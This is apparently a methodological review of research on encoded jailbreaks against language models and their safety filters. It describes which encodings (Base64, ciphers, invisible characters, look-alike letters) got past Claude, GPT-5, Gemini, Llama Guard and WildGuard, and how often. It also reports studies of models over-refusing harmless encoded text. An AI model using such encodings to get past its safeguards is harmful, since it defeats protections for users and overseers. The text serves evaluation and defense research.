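The rate would also fall if a model failed to decode the text. The judge's scale has no level for an answer that misunderstands the question, so such an answer would most likely have received a 0, the same as a refusal. The study did not measure how often each model decoded the text correctly. Claude's reply in one case shows that it noticed the trick, but a model can notice that a text is scrambled without working out what it says, and the large fall was in Gemini's rate.

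I doubt that simple letter swaps often defeat a model as capable as Gemini 2.5 Pro, so suspicion may well be the better explanation, though the data fit both.

Even if the models did recognize the disguised requests, their input-literal checks may not be strong. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju write that the models seem able to recognize harmful intent despite changes to the surface of the text, but in their own scheme, recognizing intent is the job of the input-intent checkpoint. A system with no word filter would get the same low score if its model recognized the disguised requests and refused them. The low score shows that disguising the words rarely worked, possibly because the system did not rely on matching words.

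### Whether the labels correspond to parts

The rule for locating a failure depends on which checkpoint blocked the plain request, but the experiment doesn't reveal which one did. Suppose an input check blocked a plain request, and a version aimed at the output-literal checkpoint then succeeded. Under the rule, the new version evaded the input check, but its label names the output-literal checkpoint, because the label records only which checkpoint the transformation's designers were targeting. The new version actually got past every check in the system.

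It is also hard to tell which defense stopped a failed attack. Claude fully refused 33% of the requests in the output-literal group, while GPT-5 and Gemini fully refused none. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju take this as a sign that Claude has a stronger output-literal defense. But a model that recognized the harmful request when reading it would also refuse, even with no check on its output.

For many of these requests, there may have been no separate filter to locate. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the adjustable filters for Gemini 2.5 and later models are off unless the developer turns them on, although built-in protections against a few core harms always apply. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju do not report any filter settings. For GPT-5, OpenAI describes a monitor that first checks whether a conversation concerns biology and examines it further only if it does. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet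 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes that model's classifiers as limited to content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic suggests that customers who often meet refusals from Sonnet 4.5 try Sonnet 4 instead because its usage restrictions are different, so it seems unlikely that Sonnet 4 had broader filters.

Most of the 81 requests concerned other subjects, such as hate speech, fraud and misinformation. The companies may run filters that they do not describe, but most of the refusals in the study probably came from the models' own training. A test on a model with no filters would produce the same table of four checkpoint scores, including scores for "output-stage defenses" that did not exist.

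The study's results do not separate refusals by the model from blocks by a filter, although some of the information needed to do so was probably available. Anthropic returns a special code when a classifier stops an answer and ordinary text when the model declines. Google's *Safety and content filters* lists separate codes for filter blocks on Gemini.

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju anticipate part of this criticism. They call the pipeline "a useful abstraction rather than a claim about internal architecture" and say that safety training influences all stages at once, so a model's tendencies do not divide neatly into checkpoints. This is a reasonable defense of the scheme as a way to organize tests, but if the scheme is only that, the results cannot support one of the paper's main recommendations, to strengthen output-stage filtering.

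An abstraction can also be useful because it predicts results. If each checkpoint stands for a real property of a system, transformations aimed at the same checkpoint should succeed at similar rates. The three transformations in the output-literal group did so against GPT-5, with weighted success rates of 86%, 87% and 89%. Against Claude, the same three scored 24%, 54% and 74%, a range too wide for the 51% average to summarize well. It is hard to see how one checkpoint could account for such different rates. Claude's answers seem to have depended on the particular format requested.

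### Mixed transformations and changed questions

The output-stage transformations also include a legitimate-sounding purpose, the defining feature of the input-intent group. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju acknowledge this and describe the high rates as a cumulative effect of getting past both stages. The input-intent group's rates give a rough idea of how much the purpose alone might contribute. GPT-5's weighted rate is 25 points higher for the output-literal group than for the input-intent group, but Claude's and Gemini's are each only 6 points higher. Even these differences don't isolate the effect of the output stage, because the stated purposes differ and the new format changes what the model has to write. The paper's abstract still ranks output-stage defenses as the weakest without mentioning the overlap.

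Some transformations change what the user asks for. Claude refused a plain request for a fake news article about a political candidate. Given an output-literal version of the request, it wrote a procedure for detecting misinformation campaigns, with examples of their methods. The judge rated this as full compliance on the grounds that someone could reverse-engineer the procedure, even though Claude had not written a fake article.

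The judge could not easily have noticed this because it did not have the plain request to compare the answer with. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju gave it the category of harm instead, so that the apparent severity of the request would not influence its rating.

They defend the altered questions by arguing that nobody can explain how to detect an attack without explaining how it works. That is true for some attacks, and a detailed answer about them could do real harm. But a system that refuses to write propaganda and explains how propaganda spreads may be working as its developer intended. The difference between the two responses is evidence of a failure only if the explanation is also harmful.

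The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, was also one of the models under test. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju chose it over a smaller Claude model, which had been too lenient toward answers with educational disclaimers. It agreed with manual ratings on 91 of 100 answers, and they argue that this check and the structured instructions reduce the concern about bias. Overall agreement doesn't show whether the remaining errors favored Claude, which came out safest, with a weighted rate of 42.8% against 55.9% for GPT-5 and 59.5% for Gemini. The ranking is probably still right, because Claude also had the highest share of full refusals (37.5%, against 26.2% for GPT-5 and 22.6% for Gemini), and full refusals are the easiest answers to rate. Bias toward one model also matters less for comparing checkpoints within a single system than for comparing companies.

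### A profile of sensitivity to rewording

Even without the checkpoint labels, the results show how sensitive each whole system is to different kinds of rewording. All three systems handled disguised characters about as well as plain requests or better. Euphemisms raised the weighted rate somewhat, and a legitimate-sounding purpose raised it a great deal. Changes of format affected GPT-5 much more than Claude. A company could use these results to decide which kinds of rewording to include in further tests or in training. The details may already be out of date, since the companies have released newer models and Dhahbi and Thimmaraju expect specific weaknesses to shift.

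The company can't tell from the profile whether to retrain the model, add a filter or change an existing filter's settings. For the output-intent group, it can't even tell how many of the answers were failures.

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju leave open whether a separate filter such as Llama Guard would have caught their successful attacks. Because they recorded the complete answers, they could still run those answers through such a filter without querying the three models again. That would measure how one known component responds to text it actually receives.

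## How does the ability to decode change what a result means?

Suppose three models without filters each receive 1,000 harmful requests in a cipher. The weakest decodes only 100 of the requests and answers 50. A more capable model decodes 800 and answers 320. The most capable decodes all 1,000, recognizes nearly all of them as harmful and answers 50. The weakest and most capable models have the same attack success rate, 5%, for different reasons: the weakest couldn't decode most of the requests, while the most capable decoded them all and declined most.

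Without filters, the formula for the pipeline shrinks to

h = d · (1 − r)

A more capable model usually has a higher decode rate, d, which raises the attack success rate. Its refusal rate on decoded requests, r, may be higher or lower, depending on whether its safety training carries over to the encoded form. The same 5% result therefore means different things for the two models. If the weakest model's developer improves only its decoding, its attack success rate could rise as high as 50%. The most capable model's rate can't rise this way because its decoding has no room to improve.

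Real models show a similar pattern. In *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (2026), the old Vicuna-13B and the much newer GPT-5 both gave harmful answers less often than several models released between them. Vicuna probably did so because it was worse at mathematical reasoning.

### Base64 and mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the usual explanation of why a model might decode a request and then fail to refuse it. A model first learns from a huge and varied collection of text, and its developer then trains it to refuse harmful requests using a much narrower set of examples. So the model may have abilities that its safety training never covered, which Wei and colleagues call "mismatched generalization". For instance, a model can learn Base64 from web pages without seeing an example of a refused Base64 request.

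In one study, researchers sent 32 harmful requests to several models in many forms and sorted the outcomes by hand. They labeled an outcome "unclear" if the model did not understand the request or its reply was off topic.

| Model and form | Answered | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, plain text | 3% | 97% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Base64 | 3% | 6% | 91% |
| GPT-4, plain text | 3% | 94% | 3% |
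| GPT-4, Base64 | 34% | 66% | 0% |

GPT-3.5 answered one request in 32 with or without Base64, but Base64 almost eliminated its refusals. A tester who counted only harmful answers would miss that change. Base64 raised the attack success rate for GPT-4, the more capable model, about elevenfold.

Wei and colleagues attribute GPT-3.5's result to its inability to understand complex inputs, but that is probably not the whole explanation, because in this condition the model also had to reply in Base64. When the request was in plain text and only the reply had to be in Base64, 91% of outcomes were again unclear. When only the request was encoded, 47% were unclear and GPT-3.5 refused the rest. Some of what looked like failure to read Base64 was therefore difficulty writing it, and a test that encodes both the request and the reply can't distinguish the two.

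Wei and colleagues expected the problem to grow as models learned more forms of text, and suggested that GPT-5 might be able to follow ROT13, which GPT-4 could not do reliably. Two papers from 2024 supported the link between capability and vulnerability. Handa, Zhang and colleagues argued in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* that models that decode better are more vulnerable to unfamiliar ciphers. Huang, Li and Tang concluded in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* that more capable models were more vulnerable to made-up encodings.

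*When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize* (Long, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that mismatched generalization persists: safety training still often fails to carry over to forms of language it did not include. But the 2024 claims don't hold for all capable models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a reusable attack on each of several leading models. The cost varied more than a hundredfold, and Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. FAR.AI used many kinds of attacks, so its ranking might be different for encodings alone.

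*Encrypted Skills Can Become New Security Exploits* (2026) provides more direct evidence. GPT-6 Sol recovered 94.2% of encoded instructions, but the attack succeeded in only 29.5% of cases. Two Claude models had similar recovery rates, and the attack succeeded against them in 1.4% and 20.1% of cases.

### What an encoding costs the model

A model that decodes a request and is willing to answer may still do the task badly, because the encoding makes the work harder. Daniel Zhu and three colleagues at Anthropic measured the loss in accuracy in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026). They applied 28 attacks, 19 of which use ciphers, to harmless multiple-choice questions from five biology benchmarks. Each question has a known answer, so they could compare a model's accuracy with and without the attack. They tested five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and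 tested Opus 4.6 again at maximum thinking effort. For each attack and benchmark, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, since a determined user would also look for the best way to ask.

Their main measure is the relative loss:

relative loss = 1 − (accuracy under attack ÷ accuracy without it)

Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average (20.4 percentage points), and Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost 7.7% (7.1 points). About two-thirds of Opus's loss came from one DNA cloning benchmark, where its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. On the other four benchmarks, it lost about 3 points on average.

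Better decoding seems to explain much of the difference between Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In the models' transcripts on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.793 between decoding success and precision. The models also differ in how much science they know, which may account for some of the correlation. Attacks whose encoding added more text caused larger losses (rank correlation 0.69), but how unusual the text looked had no detectable effect.

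The loss also depended on the kind of question. Averaged over all the models, it was 12.0% on WMDP Bio, which mostly requires recalling facts, and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond. To measure how much reasoning each benchmark requires, Zhu and colleagues compared the models' accuracy with and without reasoning before answering. Reasoning added about 1 point on WMDP Bio and 25 points on GPQA Diamond. Haiku 4.5 fit this pattern poorly, losing at least 30% on every benchmark. Zhu and colleagues think it usually failed at decoding, before it could reason about the question. They call the link with reasoning suggestive because it rests on five benchmarks that also differ in other ways, but they also cite work by Guo and colleagues in which models could translate a cipher accurately but reasoned poorly in it.

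The pipeline formula has no term for this loss, but a judge may rate a garbled or mistaken answer as harmless. An encoding could then lower the attack success rate without affecting decoding or refusals. The effect would probably be larger for requests that need several steps of reasoning than for those that need one remembered fact, so two testers could reach different conclusions about the same system just because their requests differ in how much reasoning they need.

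The Anthropic figures can't show how often the models would have refused harmful requests, because all the questions were harmless. The figures also don't measure decoding alone, because Zhu and colleagues graded only the final answers. A model that declined a harmless question because the attack looked suspicious would have scored the same as one that could not decode the question. Zhu and colleagues expect the trend to hold for other companies' models but tested only Claude.

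### Success among the requests a model understood

If a model can't read most of the requests in a cipher, the attack success rate is weak evidence of how the model treats the requests it can read. One remedy is to leave out the requests it didn't understand, and doing so can reverse the ranking of two encodings. In the experiments of Wei and colleagues, GPT-4 answered 34% of the requests in Base64 and 16% of those in ROT13, but 62% of the ROT13 outcomes were unclear. GPT-4 answered five of the 12 ROT13 requests with a clear outcome, or 42%. Twelve requests are too few to rank the two encodings, but ranking them by overall rate is no more reliable.

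Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, applied this remedy to eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The researchers replaced some of the words in every harmful request and sent it either in one message or in pieces over several. In some cases they also told the model to answer in a Caesar cipher, of which ROT13 is one example. They labeled 382 test cases by hand, recording whether the model had given a harmful answer and whether it had understood the question.

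| How the request arrived | Form of the answer | Success, all requests | Success, understood requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message | Plain text | 21.7% | 22.9% |
| One message | Caesar cipher | 20.2% | 38.6% |
| Several messages | Plain text | 24.5% | 26.7% |
| Several messages | Caesar cipher | 23.7% | 54.1% |

Over all requests, the cipher made no notable difference to the success rate. Among requests the models understood, it raised the rate by two-thirds for single messages and doubled it for requests spread over several messages. The overall rate changed little because the models also understood fewer requests with the cipher. A harmful answer nearly always implies that the model understood the request, so dividing the overall success rate by the rate among understood requests gives a rough estimate of the share understood. For single messages, the cipher reduced this share from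 about 95% to about 52%.

The overall rate describes the risk from those models as they were in 2024. The rate among understood requests suggests what would happen if a model got better at the cipher but its refusal behavior stayed the same. Gibbs and colleagues read it that way and warned that better comprehension could become a safety problem.

However, the forecast depends on what "understood" means. Gibbs and colleagues counted every refusal as understood and every incomprehensible answer as not understood. A model that refused because a list of odd word substitutions looked suspicious would have counted as understanding the request, even if it had not worked out what the request was. The questions were also disguised in the same way whether or not the answer had to be in cipher, so the fall in understanding probably came mostly from models failing to write the cipher rather than failing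 to read the question.

Pooling the eight models can also distort the success rate among understood requests. GPT-3.5 understood 25% of the single-message attacks and Claude 3 Opus understood 93.5%, so some models contribute more of the understood requests than others. Suppose that a strong model answers 40 of 100 harmful requests, whether they are in plain text or cipher, and that a weak model refuses all 100 in plain text and understands none in cipher. In plain text, the two models understand 200 requests and answer 40, which is 20%. In cipher, they understand 100 and answer 40, which is 40%. The success rate among understood requests has doubled, although the overall rate is still 20% and neither model has become more willing to answer a request it understands.

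This invented example reproduces the pattern in the single-message results fairly closely. A pooled figure can't rule out that the mix of models caused that pattern, though the example doesn't show that it did. A tester can avoid the problem by calculating the rate separately for each model.

The same thing can happen within one model if it decodes short, simple requests more easily than long ones and also refuses them at a different rate. The fair comparison is between the encoded requests that the model decoded and the plain versions of those same requests. This comparison needs a large enough sample, because leaving out the undecoded requests can leave very few. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that does not concern encodings, reports a similar rate, counting only cases in which the agent completed its task. One combination of agent and model reached 100% in one category,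 but based on only three cases.

### Harmless requests in the same encoding

A model that can decode a request may also refuse it regardless of what it says, because the model refuses nearly everything written in that form. To detect this, a tester needs a benign control, a set of harmless requests in the same encoding. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, ran this control on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, and replaced many of the Latin letters with Cyrillic letters that look the same.

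Test messages of this kind usually announce the encoding before giving the encoded text. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a condition that kept the announcement but left the request in plain text. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model refused, followed by the share of harmless requests it refused.

| Model | Plain text | Announcement, plain text | Announcement, encoded text |
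|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 93% / 10% | 99% / 83% | 98% / 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 93% / 11% | 92% / 12% | 88% / 33% |
| Tülu 3 | 96% / 16% | 98% / 46% | 93% / 50% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 37% / 1% | 60% / 12% | 91% / 64% |

Under the encoding, Llama refused the most harmful requests of the four models, which makes it the safest by that measure alone. But it also refused 99 of the 100 harmless requests, so its refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful. Qwen refused slightly fewer harmful requests and still answered two-thirds of the harmless ones. The "harm gap", which Zhang and colleagues define as the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, was −1 point for Llama and 55 points for Qwen.

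Most of the change in Llama's refusals came from the sentence announcing the encoding, which alone raised its refusals of harmless requests from 10% to 83%. A tester who compared only the first and last columns would have attributed the whole change to the encoding. For Qwen, the announcement made almost no difference, and the changed letters accounted for nearly all of the effect. So a tester can't estimate the announcement's effect on one model and subtract it from another's results.

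When asked, all four models could restate at least 88% of the text encoded with Cyrillic letters, so Llama's refusals did not come from an inability to read it. When requests were encoded in the bold letters of mathematical notation, Mistral refused all of them, harmful and harmless, and could decode none. Llama's refusal rate with Cyrillic letters is almost identical to Mistral's with bold letters, and only the decode rates show that the causes differ.

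A reply recorded as a refusal may not mean that the model declined the request. The judge in this study had instructions to count a reply as a refusal if it only repeated the request or was irrelevant to it. When two annotators checked a sample, one put 49% of the judge's refusals in that category and the other put 63% there. Zhang and colleagues excluded encodings for which repeated text would have distorted the harm gap, and the Cyrillic letters passed that check. In a study without such a check, many of a weak model's refusals may be confused replies.

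Benign controls are rare in this field. Wei and colleagues ran a single harmless request with each attack and noticed that Claude sometimes refused it. Zhang and colleagues looked at eleven papers on attacks that change the form of a request and found only one that reported how often models wrongly rejected harmless requests in the paper's own encodings. Zhang and colleagues' own results come from small models, and the most capable models may behave differently.

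Some operators may be happy for a model to refuse all text in disguised letters, since few ordinary users write that way. Zhang and colleagues take no position on this. But the model is refusing because of the text's form, so the refusal offers no protection once a user finds a form that the model doesn't treat as unusual. It could also disappear if the developer later trained the model to refuse unusual text less often.

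### New versions and reasoning settings

A new version of a model can have a higher attack success rate on encoded requests just because it decodes more of them. Developers often run the same tests on each new version and treat a higher rate as a step backward, so they can mistake better decoding for weaker safety training. Suppose that an old version decodes 20% of the requests and refuses 80% of those, and a new version decodes 90% and refuses 90% of those. The attack success rate rises from 4% to 9%. Users can get harmful answers more often from the new version, which is a real problem, but its safety training has not become weaker, since it refuses a larger share of the requests it decodes.

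Comparing versions can also miss an improvement. The developers of Tülu 3 released copies of the model from successive stages of training, and Zhang and colleagues tested them with the Cyrillic letters. Between the first stage and the last, refusals of harmful requests, the usual measure, went from 99% to 94%, a difference of five requests that could be chance. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 79% to 48%, so the harm gap grew from 20 points to 46 even though the usual measure showed no improvement. The gap in plain text grew by almost the same amount, from 55 points to 80, so the encoded results remained about as far behind the plain ones as before.

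The amount of reasoning a model does before it answers can change both how well it decodes a request and whether it refuses. Under the attacks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Opus 4.6 lost about 17% of its accuracy on GPQA Diamond without extended thinking and about 6% with maximum thinking. Reasoning may also make a model harder to attack. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026), switching on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast coincided with a drop of 44.83 percentage points in the success rate of attacks spread over several messages. Those attacks did not depend on encodings, so it is unclear whether better decoding or greater resistance to attack would have the larger effect on an enciphered request. To measure the effect of the encoding, a tester has to use the same reasoning setting for the plain and encoded requests.

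Asking a model to restate each encoded request in plain text may overestimate the decode rate, because the model may decode less carefully when it simply receives the text and has to answer. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the most capable models most often scored best when the instructions told them to decode the whole text before doing anything else.

A model may also decline to restate a harmful request that it has decoded, which would make the measured decode rate too low. Testing with harmless requests in the same encoding largely avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues measured decoding separately for harmful and harmless requests, and the two rates were within 2 percentage points of each other in 15 of 16 comparisons. If a model refuses to restate even the harmless requests, as Llama may well have done when an announcement preceded them, the tester should record its decode rate as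 unknown rather than zero.

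## When an encoded request passes a filter, could the filter not read it or did it not act?

Meta's filter Llama Guard 3 blocked 98 of 100 harmful requests in plain text but only 2 of the same requests in ROT13. WildGuard blocked 99 in plain text and none in ROT13. *Unread or Unenforced?*, the September 2026 study that reports these figures, tested each filter by itself, so neither a main model nor an orchestration layer can have caused the drop. The filter may never have recovered the content of the enciphered request, leaving it "unread", or it may have recovered the content and returned "safe" anyway, which makes the failure "unenforced".

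If the filter could not read the request, a developer can add software that decodes text before the filter receives it, or use a filter that reads encoded text better. If the filter read the request but did not block it, it needs a better decision rule, such as a stricter threshold or more training on which requests to block. *Unread or Unenforced?* argues that more training on verdicts cannot fix a failure to read, because the filter's activations contain nothing a better rule could use. That may be too strong, since enough enciphered training examples might also teach the filter the cipher. Still, teaching a filter to read takes a very different training set from changing only its verdicts.

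A tester can ask a chat model to restate an encoded request, but Llama Guard and WildGuard have fixed prompt formats and return only a verdict. The study therefore looked for the request's content in the filters' activations.

### Reading content with a linear probe

For each piece of text, every layer of a filter like Llama Guard computes a list of several thousand numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

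score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Researchers fit the probe's weights so that harmful requests score high and harmless ones score low. If the probe then sorts new requests well, the activations contain information that separates the two kinds. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1.

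The researchers fitted the probe on plain text and then applied it unchanged to encoded requests. Refitting it on encoded requests would have been circular, because a probe can learn any difference between two sets of text, including differences unrelated to meaning. A probe fitted on plain text has learned what the activations look like when the filter reads a harmful request in ordinary English. If an encoded request produces a similar pattern, the filter has probably recovered some of its meaning.

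The test used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, so the probe could not succeed just by recognizing the subject. The researchers encoded each request in 19 ways. Twelve were ciphers and character codes, such as Base64 and Morse, and two changed the order of words or letters. The other five changed only the surface of the text, for example by adding invisible characters or swapping in look-alike letters.

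Combining the probe's reading with the filter's verdict gives four cells:

| | Blocked | Not blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **Decoded** | The filter recovered the content and blocked it | Unenforced |
| **Not decoded** | The filter reacted to something else, perhaps the form | Unread |

The researchers counted a request as decoded if it scored higher than three-quarters of the harmless requests in the same encoding. If the probe was unreliable for an encoding, they labeled it "unmeasured" and did not assign its requests to the cells.

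### How the controls shrank the result

Most of the work was deciding when to trust the probe. The table shows how many of the 19 encodings remained after each control.

| Control | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test against chance | 17 | 12 |
| Test matched for length | 6 | 7 |
| Comparison with undecodable encodings | 4 | 4 |
| Probe tested on requests it had not seen | 3 | 4 |
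| Harmless plain text with the encoding's announcement | 3 | 3 |

The ordinary test shuffles the labels "harmful" and "harmless" many times and checks whether the probe does better with the true labels than with shuffled ones. By this test, both filters seemed to decode most of the encodings, although they blocked almost nothing in many of them. But the harmful requests averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74, and every encoding preserved this difference. Someone who guessed that the longer request was the harmful one would be right about 65% of the time. When the researchers shuffled labels only among requests of similar length, more than half of the apparent successes disappeared.

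As a control, they then used the language models from which the two filters were built. One could not restate any request in 12 of the encodings, and the other could not in 14. If the filters inherited these limits, the probe was not detecting decoded content in those encodings. The researchers set a threshold at the probe's mean AUROC across them plus two standard deviations, and required every other encoding to exceed it. This removed what had been the study's most striking finding, that Llama Guard seemed to decode 77 of 100 harmful requests in a Caesar cipher and block none. The model behind Llama Guard could not decode that cipher at all.

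The earlier tests used encoded versions of the same requests that the probe was fitted on. The probe could therefore have classified an encoded request correctly because it had been fitted on the original. To check this, the researchers fitted the probe on half of the requests and tested it on the other half, using 200 random splits. The highest AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.845.

The last control checked whether a filter was reacting to the sentence that accompanied each encoded request and named its encoding. With the sentence for one encoding, WildGuard blocked 44 of 100 harmless requests in plain text, but only 25 of the 100 encoded harmful ones. The sentence probably did not cause the blocks on harmless requests, since WildGuard blocked 45 of them without it. Either way, its blocks in that encoding were not evidence that it had recognized harm, and the researchers dropped the encoding.

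These controls matter for any study that claims a filter could read the requests it let through. If a probe responds to something other than content, its most striking results will come where the filter blocks nothing, because every false reading there looks like a request the filter read but did not block.

### The failures that remained

Three encodings survived for each filter. One only reverses the order of the words, which leaves every word readable, so the researchers treated it as a check on the method. For the second, look-alike letters, they could not distinguish the estimated number of unenforced requests from zero. For the third, text interleaved with invisible characters, the study reports about 8 unenforced requests per 100 for Llama Guard and 7 for WildGuard. These figures were 17 and 23 before the researchers tested the probe on unseen requests.

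I think even these small numbers overstate the evidence that the filters decoded requests they let through. Llama Guard let through 17 of the 100 harmful requests in this encoding, and WildGuard let through 29. The threshold is set to count a quarter of harmless requests as decoded. If the filters had decoded none of the requests they let through, and those requests scored like harmless ones, the probe would still have marked about 4 of the 17 and 7 of the 29 as decoded. The WildGuard result is therefore what the threshold would produce by itself. Llama Guard's 8 is about twice the expected number, but results ranged from 2 to 16 across random splits. The study treats both counts as lower bounds because a probe tends to miss some decoded content in requests it was not trained on. That may be true, but the counts should be compared with the expected 4 and 7 rather than with zero.

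There is better evidence that the filters recover content from this encoding in general. The AUROC was about 0.77 for both, well above the level for undecodable encodings. But both filters also blocked most of the harmful requests, so much of the recovered content may belong to requests they stopped. It remains uncertain whether they recovered content from the few that got through.

Neither filter blocked more than 2 of 100 harmful requests in any of the 12 ciphers and character codes. *Unread or Unenforced?* calls these encodings unmeasured rather than unread, because its linear probe looked at only two positions in the text and finds content only if a weighted sum can extract it. A filter could hold the content in a more complicated form or spread it over many positions. "Unread" seems the likelier explanation where the underlying model could not restate anything, but that evidence comes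 from a related model and not from the filter.

The probe does not always show why two filters differ. When the researchers replaced ordinary letters with the wider versions used in East Asian typography, Llama Guard blocked 85 of 100 harmful requests and WildGuard blocked none. The probe was unreliable for both filters, so it cannot show whether WildGuard failed to read the letters or read them and did not act.

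The study found little sign that filters block requests because of their form alone. In the surviving encodings, at most 1 harmful request per 100 was blocked without being decoded. But this figure comes from a more generous threshold and from the probe that had already seen the requests. At the usual threshold, with unseen requests, the figure is 7 to 26 per 100, so whether filters block requests for their form alone is still an open question.

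### Presence and use

Even a reliable probe shows only that a filter's activations contain information, which the filter may not use to reach its verdict. To test whether the filter uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the verdict changes. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports such a test on chat models, in which removing a single pattern from the activations sharply reduced refusals.

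Another way is to copy activations from one request to another. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, paired harmful questions with harmless ones with the same structure, then copied activations from the harmful question into the model's processing of the harmless one. When the model then refused the harmless question, the copied activations were enough to cause the refusal. Copying had the strongest effect in the middle layers, just after the harmful word.

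*Unread or Unenforced?* leaves it to later work to remove the harmfulness pattern and see whether Llama Guard's verdicts change. If Llama Guard then passed requests that it normally blocks, that would show its verdict depends on the pattern, and the next question would be why the same pattern did not lead to a block in the requests that got through. If the verdicts stayed the same, the probe would have found information that the filter does not use, and adjusting the decision rule might be harder than the word "unenforced" suggests.

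### Decoding before filtering

Many operators will care more about a fix than about what the filter had recovered from the encoded request. *Blind, Not Weak*, from July 2026, tested a fix that requires no access to the filter's activations. Before the filter sees a request, the main model transcribes any image and restates the request in plain language. The filter judges the restatement, and if it passes, the main model answers the original request. In a stricter version, the filter checks both the restatement and the text before decoding, and blocks the request if it flags either.

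The researchers tested five filters with two models that accept images. They disguised 100 harmful requests in eleven ways, five using text and six using images, and counted an attack as successful if any of the eleven produced a harmful answer. The table shows the results for the model Qwen2.5-VL. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the share of harmless requests refused. These harmless requests came from a set that often triggers mistaken refusals. With no filter, the figures were 89% and 26%.

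| Filter | Filter alone | Decoding first | Decoding and checking both texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 77% / 48% | 68% / 62% | 43% / 83% |
| Qwen3Guard | 75% / 49% | 68% / 62% | 50% / 83% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 84% / 65% | 71% / 59% | 63% / 85% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% / 29% | 78% / 33% | 49% / 36% |
| ThinkGuard | 79% / 44% | 81% / 47% | 58% / 62% |

Decoding alone helped three filters a little and made Llama Guard worse. Llama Guard blocked 94% of harmful requests disguised as programming tasks, but only 21% of the plain restatements. The restatements had evidently lost something. Llama Guard had also flagged many harmless requests in the same disguise, so it probably blocked some of the harmful ones because of the disguise itself.

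Checking both texts produced the larger safety gains. It lowered attack success for every filter with both models, but it usually made the system refuse far more harmless requests. None of the 30 combinations of filter, model and method brought attack success down to 40% while refusing fewer than 70% of harmless requests. Adding a defense that paraphrases each request several times and takes a vote lowered attack success to 30% in one test, but the system still refused 84% of harmless requests.

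Some of these filters never receive images, so they can't judge the text in one until it is transcribed. In a separate experiment on the six image disguises, giving WildGuard the raw transcript raised its block rate on harmful requests from 9% to 92%. Having the main model also decode the transcript undid some of this gain, lowering the rate to 69%. Most of the original request's words survived in the transcript, but fewer than half survived decoding.

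### What a successful repair proves

Suppose an operator strips the invisible characters from every request, and Llama Guard then blocks the 17 it had let through. This would happen whether the filter had been unable to read the disguised text or had read it but its decision rule had failed, because cleaning returns the request to a form that the filter can read and its rule works on. The repair shows only that the filter can handle these requests in plain text, which an encoding comparison already shows by testing the plain versions. *Unread or Unenforced?* makes a similar point about DecipherGuard, an earlier system that decodes requests before filtering them. DecipherGuard's success showed that the pipeline lacked a decoding step, but not whether the filter had already recovered the content internally.

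If a filter still misses encoded requests after a model has tried to decode them, a tester cannot tell why without checking the decoder's output. In *Blind, Not Weak*, filters blocked about 97% of harmful requests in plain text but only 18% to 27% of those that had been disguised as programming tasks and then restated by a decoding model. The restatement matched the original request in only 3% or 4% of those cases, and in none of the Base64 cases. A tester who saw only the low block rates might blame the filter's decision rule, when the filter had received a poor restatement.

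Retraining only the filter's last step, its decision rule, on some of the encoded requests would be more informative. If the filter then blocked other harmful requests in that encoding and passed harmless ones, the content must already have been in its activations. But the retrained step is a linear probe whose output is used to block requests, so it needs the same controls for length and for requests used in training.

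If an accurate decoder takes little compute, such as one that removes invisible characters, the operator can repair either fault without knowing which one occurred. The diagnosis matters more for encodings that are hard to reverse, because the developer then has to decide whether to improve how the filter reads requests or how it judges them.

### Recognizing harm without refusing

Similarly, the main model may fail to recognize that a request is harmful, or recognize it and answer anyway. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that models represent harmfulness and refusal differently. At the last word of the user's request, activations for harmful requests resembled one another whether or not the model went on to refuse. At the end of the prompt, after the fixed text that marks the start of the model's turn, activations clustered by whether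 the model would refuse.

To test whether these patterns affected behavior, Zhao and colleagues appended a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness pattern to the models' activations tended to change their answer from no to yes. Adding the refusal pattern generally left the answer at no, although it could make the models refuse harmless requests. This is better evidence than a probe alone because the researchers changed the activations and saw that the two patterns had different effects.

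They also built a detector called Latent Guard, which compares a request's activations with those of typical harmful and harmless requests. On harmful requests worded persuasively, it was right 75% of the time with the model Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3 was right 17.8% of the time.

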